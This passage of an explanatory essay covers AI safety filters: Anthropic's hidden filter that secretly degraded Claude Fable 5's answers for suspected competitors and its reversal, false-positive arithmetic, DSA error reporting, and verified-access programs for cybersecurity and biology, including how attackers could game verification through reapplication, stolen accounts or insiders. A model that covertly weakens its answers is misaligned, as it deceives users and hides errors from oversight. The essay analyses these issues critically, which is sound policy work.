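Anthropic says it did this because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms.

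Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety serves to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calls the visible biology and security filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden filter damaging.

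The average of 0.03% understates how much the affected organizations could have lost. If those organizations, 0.1% of the total, produced 0.1% of the traffic, the filter would have weakened up to 30% of their answers. If they were heavy users who produced 1% of the traffic, it would have weakened up to 3%.

Other users could not be sure that they were unaffected. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 2% of requests for ordinary reasons. For an average user, the chance that a poor answer was a weakened one is about 0.03/2.03, or 1.5%. At an organization where the filter weakens 3% of answers, it is about 60%. A researcher there might spend days on a flawed design, or decide that an idea doesn't work because the model handled it badly. A hidden false alarm therefore does more harm than an open refusal, after which the researcher can at least use another model.

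Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company had chosen an invisible one, which can have a narrower target, to launch quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

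The formula for repeated attempts shows why visibility could raise false alarms. Suppose a hidden filter catches 80% of forbidden requests, and users never retry because they don't know that it fired. If the filter becomes visible and users try ten wordings, stopping 80% of them requires a recall per attempt of

R = 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 0.978

For the narrow filter in the earlier example, with a d′ of 4.9, raising recall from 80% to 97.8% increases the false-positive rate roughly 80 times, from about 0.002% to 0.17%. The true factor is probably much smaller, because the ten attempts would not be independent and bell curves are unreliable so far into the tails. But an increase is consistent with Anthropic's warning to Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

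Outsiders could not check the claim that the hidden filter made few mistakes. Users report false alarms only when they notice them, so hiding the filter removed the evidence that would normally lead an operator to correct its threshold. The visible version also produced little evidence at first, because the model went offline on June 12 under the government's export controls.

This case also shows that an operator may benefit from a false alarm if the filter wrongly blocks a potential competitor. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic kept the restriction partly because its terms forbid using the model to build competing systems, and partly to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and software. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction entirely. Safety, national security and commercial interest are all reasons to have the same filter, so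 we can't infer from its existence which of them determined the threshold.

### What operators have to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* sets a common format for these reports, with data collection from July 2025 and the first reports in early 2026. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

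In its report for the second half of 2025, TikTok said it removed about 112 million items, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved accurate. That implies about 2.5 million mistakes.

| | TikTok | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
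| Share of decisions that were wrong | 2.4% | about 9% | about 8% |
| Decisions covered | Automated | All removals | All removals |
| Region | EU | World | World |
| Period | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026 |

TikTok's filters are not necessarily better, because the companies measure different decisions under different rules, and a platform that removes mostly obvious violations will have a low error rate even if it misses a great deal. All three figures also average over every kind of harm. The new format lets readers compare the number of moderation decisions in areas such as scams and the protection of minors, but the DSA itself requires the largest platforms to break down accuracy by language, not by harm. Readers therefore can't use these headline rates to check whether filters for fraud make more mistakes than filters for terrorism. The closest comparison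 is still between the error figures for known abuse images and grooming, which companies report under a different EU law.

The DSA requires platforms to disclose their false alarms, but it was written for services that distribute what users post, and a chatbot that refuses a request doesn't remove anyone's post. The rules Anthropic names in its compliance framework are California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The California law centers on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and the European code centers on assessing and reducing the gravest risks. AI companies therefore have to disclose some of their worst misses, but neither set of rules appears to require them to publish how often their filters refuse harmless requests.

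The DSA's error rate would not work well in AI law, at least if regulators read it as the share of flags that are wrong. In the earlier example, the narrow filter would have an error rate of 98% and the diffuse one 86%, although the narrow filter is far better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A regulator would learn more from the false-positive rate in each subject, meaning the share of harmless requests that are flagged. A company can estimate that rate by reviewing samples, without having to find harmful requests that its filter missed.

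## Access for verified users

Changing a filter's threshold changes its errors for every user. A company can also keep its filter unchanged for most people and relax it for those who prove who they are and what work they do. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity, and Anthropic does it for cybersecurity and biology.

### Three programs

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls this access Daybreak and divides it into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for authorized attacks. Individuals must verify their identity when they set up access. Organizations first complete a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, an identity verification company, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise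 Daybreak onboarding*.

Blue access reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but Blue users face the same safeguards as everyone else on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models. Red access reduces refusals on those models too and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialized for security. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. OpenAI suggests that users test their access by asking for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. If access is not set up correctly, the model may refuse and offer a defensive tool instead.

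Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program is for professional biologists, whose dual-use questions Fable 5 still sends to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that this program had enrolled its first participants by September, in partnership with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

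| Tier | Who may apply | What the company requires | Work it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Identity or business check; for individuals, a paid plan and a physical security key | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on | Penetration testing, exploit development |
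| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business details, a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, validating flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of offensive security work, and background checks | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
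| Anthropic Life Sciences | Life science professionals | Vetting | Biology research and drug development |

All three programs keep some safeguards. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction in every cyber tier, and approval for cyber work does not loosen the biology filter.

Approval for Anthropic's Defense Access should take two days. Red Team Access should take two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Both companies normally limit approved users to their own organization's security work. Anthropic reviews client work separately, so a testing firm needs a second approval before using its access for clients.

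In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation relies on the applicant's word, much like a claim of permission typed into a chat, but it comes from a named organization that can lose its access if the claim turns out to be false.

### What sorting does to the numbers

Suppose 1% of high-risk dual-use requests come from attackers, and verification admits the people behind 80% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the attackers' requests. These rates are invented. Out of 10,000 requests:

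| | Everyone | Verified group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 9,900 | 7,920 | 1,980 |
| Attackers' requests | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Harmful share | 1% | 0.06% | 4.6% |

If the company used to block the whole category for everyone and now blocks it only for the open group, it wrongly blocks 1,980 legitimate requests instead of 9,900, or 80% fewer. It also lets through five attackers' requests that it used to block.

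Verification is itself a screening test, so the odds formula applies to it. Let A_h be the share of attackers' requests it admits and A_l the share of legitimate ones. Then

odds of harm, verified group = p / (1 − p) × A_h / A_l

odds of harm, open group = p / (1 − p) × (1 − A_h) / (1 − A_l)

Here the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 1,584 in the verified group and about 1 to 21 in the open group. By the cost rule, a company that cannot sort its users should block the category if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that can sort them should block only the open group if that ratio is between about 21 and 1,584, and both groups if it is higher.

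Sorting users can therefore lead to more false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, a company that could not sort users would allow every request. If it could sort them, it would block the open group's requests, including 1,980 legitimate ones that it used to answer. The total harm from errors would still fall from 5,000 units to 2,230, because 95 of the 100 misses would disappear.

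The same verification would be too weak for the million-to-one ratio discussed for biology. If one biology request in 2,000 were harmful, the share in the verified group would be about one in 32,000. Reducing that share to one in a million while still admitting 80% of legitimate requests would require verification to admit only about 0.16% of attackers' requests. A biology program therefore needs much stricter vetting than in the example, or a filter and monitoring that stay active after approval.

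Counting requests also understates how many people are left out. If 99 professionals send 80 legitimate requests each and 1,980 other people send one each, verifying the professionals covers 80% of the requests but fewer than 5% of the people. The others gain nothing and may even lose, because professionals with large accounts are best placed to complain about a bad filter and have less reason to once they are verified.

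### Tumors do not apply for the short queue

Doctors also sort people by risk before deciding how closely to examine them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings when a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk score.

The trial supports directing effort to the group with higher prevalence. It gives weaker support for relaxing a filter, because a radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram and no one was trying to hide a tumor by getting a low score. Airport security is a closer comparison, because attackers can try to qualify for lighter screening. American airports offer it to travelers who have passed a background check, and a group planning an attack could have several members apply and send whichever one is approved.

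AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt by an attacker had an independent 5% chance of approval, 14 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one approval. Real attempts are not independent. The same forged certificate should fail the same check each time, but an applicant can also learn what evidence to bring. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Checking at the source matters because fraud networks have invented law firms and made fake bar membership cards.

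### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who cannot pass the check may take over the account of someone who has passed it. In the example, one stolen account that sent 100 requests would raise the harmful share of the verified group's requests from 0.06% to 1.3%, which is higher than the harmful share before any sorting.

Both companies address this risk with sign-in rules. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key, and it disables password sign-in and standard email recovery for them. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests from software only if they come from network addresses the customer has listed. Anthropic requires organizations to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make stolen passwords and keys much less useful, but they give less protection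 if the attacker already controls a tester's signed-in computer.

Insiders can misuse their own access without stealing anyone else's. A penetration tester with real certificates can attack a former employer, and no identity check reveals that intention. Anthropic asks organizations with Red Team Access to attest that they run background checks, but these checks are better at finding past offenses than predicting future ones. Still, named users have more to lose than anonymous ones, so verification may deter some misuse that it cannot detect.

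The companies also monitor verified users, but this is hard when the approved work consists of attacks. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests in the verified group and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about 5% of its flags would be right, and the false-positive rate could easily be higher among people who write exploits for a living. Comparing the target of each action with the list of systems the tester may attack would give better evidence. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends that customers do this before an AI agent takes any sensitive action. Because the customer has to build the check, it can restrain a careless agent or employee but not a dishonest customer.

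A false alarm can also do more harm after verification than before. If suspicious activity passes OpenAI's thresholds, the company may temporarily revoke access for an entire organization. If the organization labels its traffic by user, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one person after human review and warnings. Users can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

In biology, verification may be least effective against the attackers who worry Anthropic most. The company cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a state can put forward real scientists with degrees and a registered laboratory. The average A_h may be low while the figure for these applicants is far higher, just as a polygraph's average recall is a poor guide to how often it catches trained spies.

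Verified users with honest intentions can still cause harm by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that laboratory accidents have long caused biological harm, in legitimate research as well as in weapons programs. Verification lowers the share of malicious users, but if the access it grants helps scientists run more ambitious experiments, accidents could increase. GovAI therefore wants stronger biosafety alongside measures against deliberate misuse.

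### Legitimate users without credentials

Independent researchers can join both cyber programs only at the lowest tier, which lets them analyze malware with fewer refusals but doesn't cover exploit development or penetration testing. A 17-year-old cannot join Daybreak, however skilled at finding software flaws. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can still get Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. A new firm has to build that record without the access its competitors have.

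Biology has similar outsiders, including hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories, which GovAI describes as "gray zone" actors with benign or ambiguous intent. A university can vouch for a student in its laboratory, but someone working in a garage has no institution to do so. Denying these actors access may be reasonable because they also tend to lack trained safety staff, but the decision then rests on their ability to work safely rather than on any sign of malice.

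Both companies offer financial help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to seek subsidized access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits make the service more affordable but do not help people who cannot document their work.

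How much unverified users lose depends on the task. On a test of coding by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Most programmers and scientists therefore lose little by not being verified, but a penetration tester may be unable to use the public version for the main part of the job.

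In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit international partners. Anthropic's current rules for the cyber program list no nationality requirement. Nationality would be a poor test because it would exclude most of the world's defenders without screening out domestic criminals.

### Privacy

Applicants give up some privacy to join. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It also normally requires data retention for everyone in the cyber program, and the default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include an exemption from data retention, which requires a separate request.

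Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that the government might gain a view into safety monitoring, because the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government. The order covers models, not customers' conversations, so the match isn't evidence that officials read those conversations. Still, a security team's conversations may describe flaws it hasn't yet fixed, and thieves could target any stored copy.

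Anthropic has responded with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This can expose a rogue employee, but it would be much less useful against a front company, whose reviewers would be part of the scheme. The system is not yet generally available, and in the meantime some customers who were already exempt from retention can remain so.

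OpenAI takes a different approach with customers whose data it does not retain, adding blocks on individual suspicious requests. An operator that cannot review an account's history has to rely more on the evidence in a single exchange, so these customers may face more false alarms in exchange for their privacy.

### Models without filters

A rejected attacker can download a model with publicly available weights and run it without identity checks or company monitoring. If that model is just as capable, verification provides little protection, and blocking unverified users mainly inconveniences honest people who prefer the commercial service.

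Anthropic justifies restricting access, as it does in biology, by saying that its best models can do things that others cannot. If so, access rules should loosen as freely available models catch up. Giving defenders early access can help even if attackers later get an equally good model, because defenders can fix flaws before then.

### Where no credential helps

Verification works in cybersecurity and biology because most people who need the riskiest help are professionals. Security testers have certificates and clients, biologists work for laboratories, and both leave public records of their work. A criminal can fake these records, but doing so takes effort, so A_h can be much lower than A_l.

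Almost anyone may need to write a firm letter about an unpaid bill, so a company that verified only licensed debt collectors would exclude a plumber with one late customer. If it accepted any registered business instead, scammers could register businesses too. When verification admits harmful and legitimate users at the same rate (A_h = A_l), the ratio is 1 and each group's share of users stays the same, however carefully the company checks documents. Verification is no easier for political comments, because requiring credentials would exclude most citizens.

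Verifying a user's name doesn't show whether they will use a text to harass someone. A man who sends a satirical poem to an official's home every night may have a valid passport and no criminal record. Knowing his identity would help the police after the official complained, but it would not have helped the filter predict the harassment when he asked for the poem.

The distinction between legitimate users and attackers does not apply to suicidal thoughts, because the filter exists to protect the person asking. A nurse could prove her profession and get franker answers about overdoses, but nurses can be suicidal too. Asking everyone else for photo ID before they could talk about despair would drive away some of the people who most need a reply. Knowing a user's age does help a company apply stricter settings to teenagers, who may need more protection, but it does not show whether a particular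 user's request is safe to answer.
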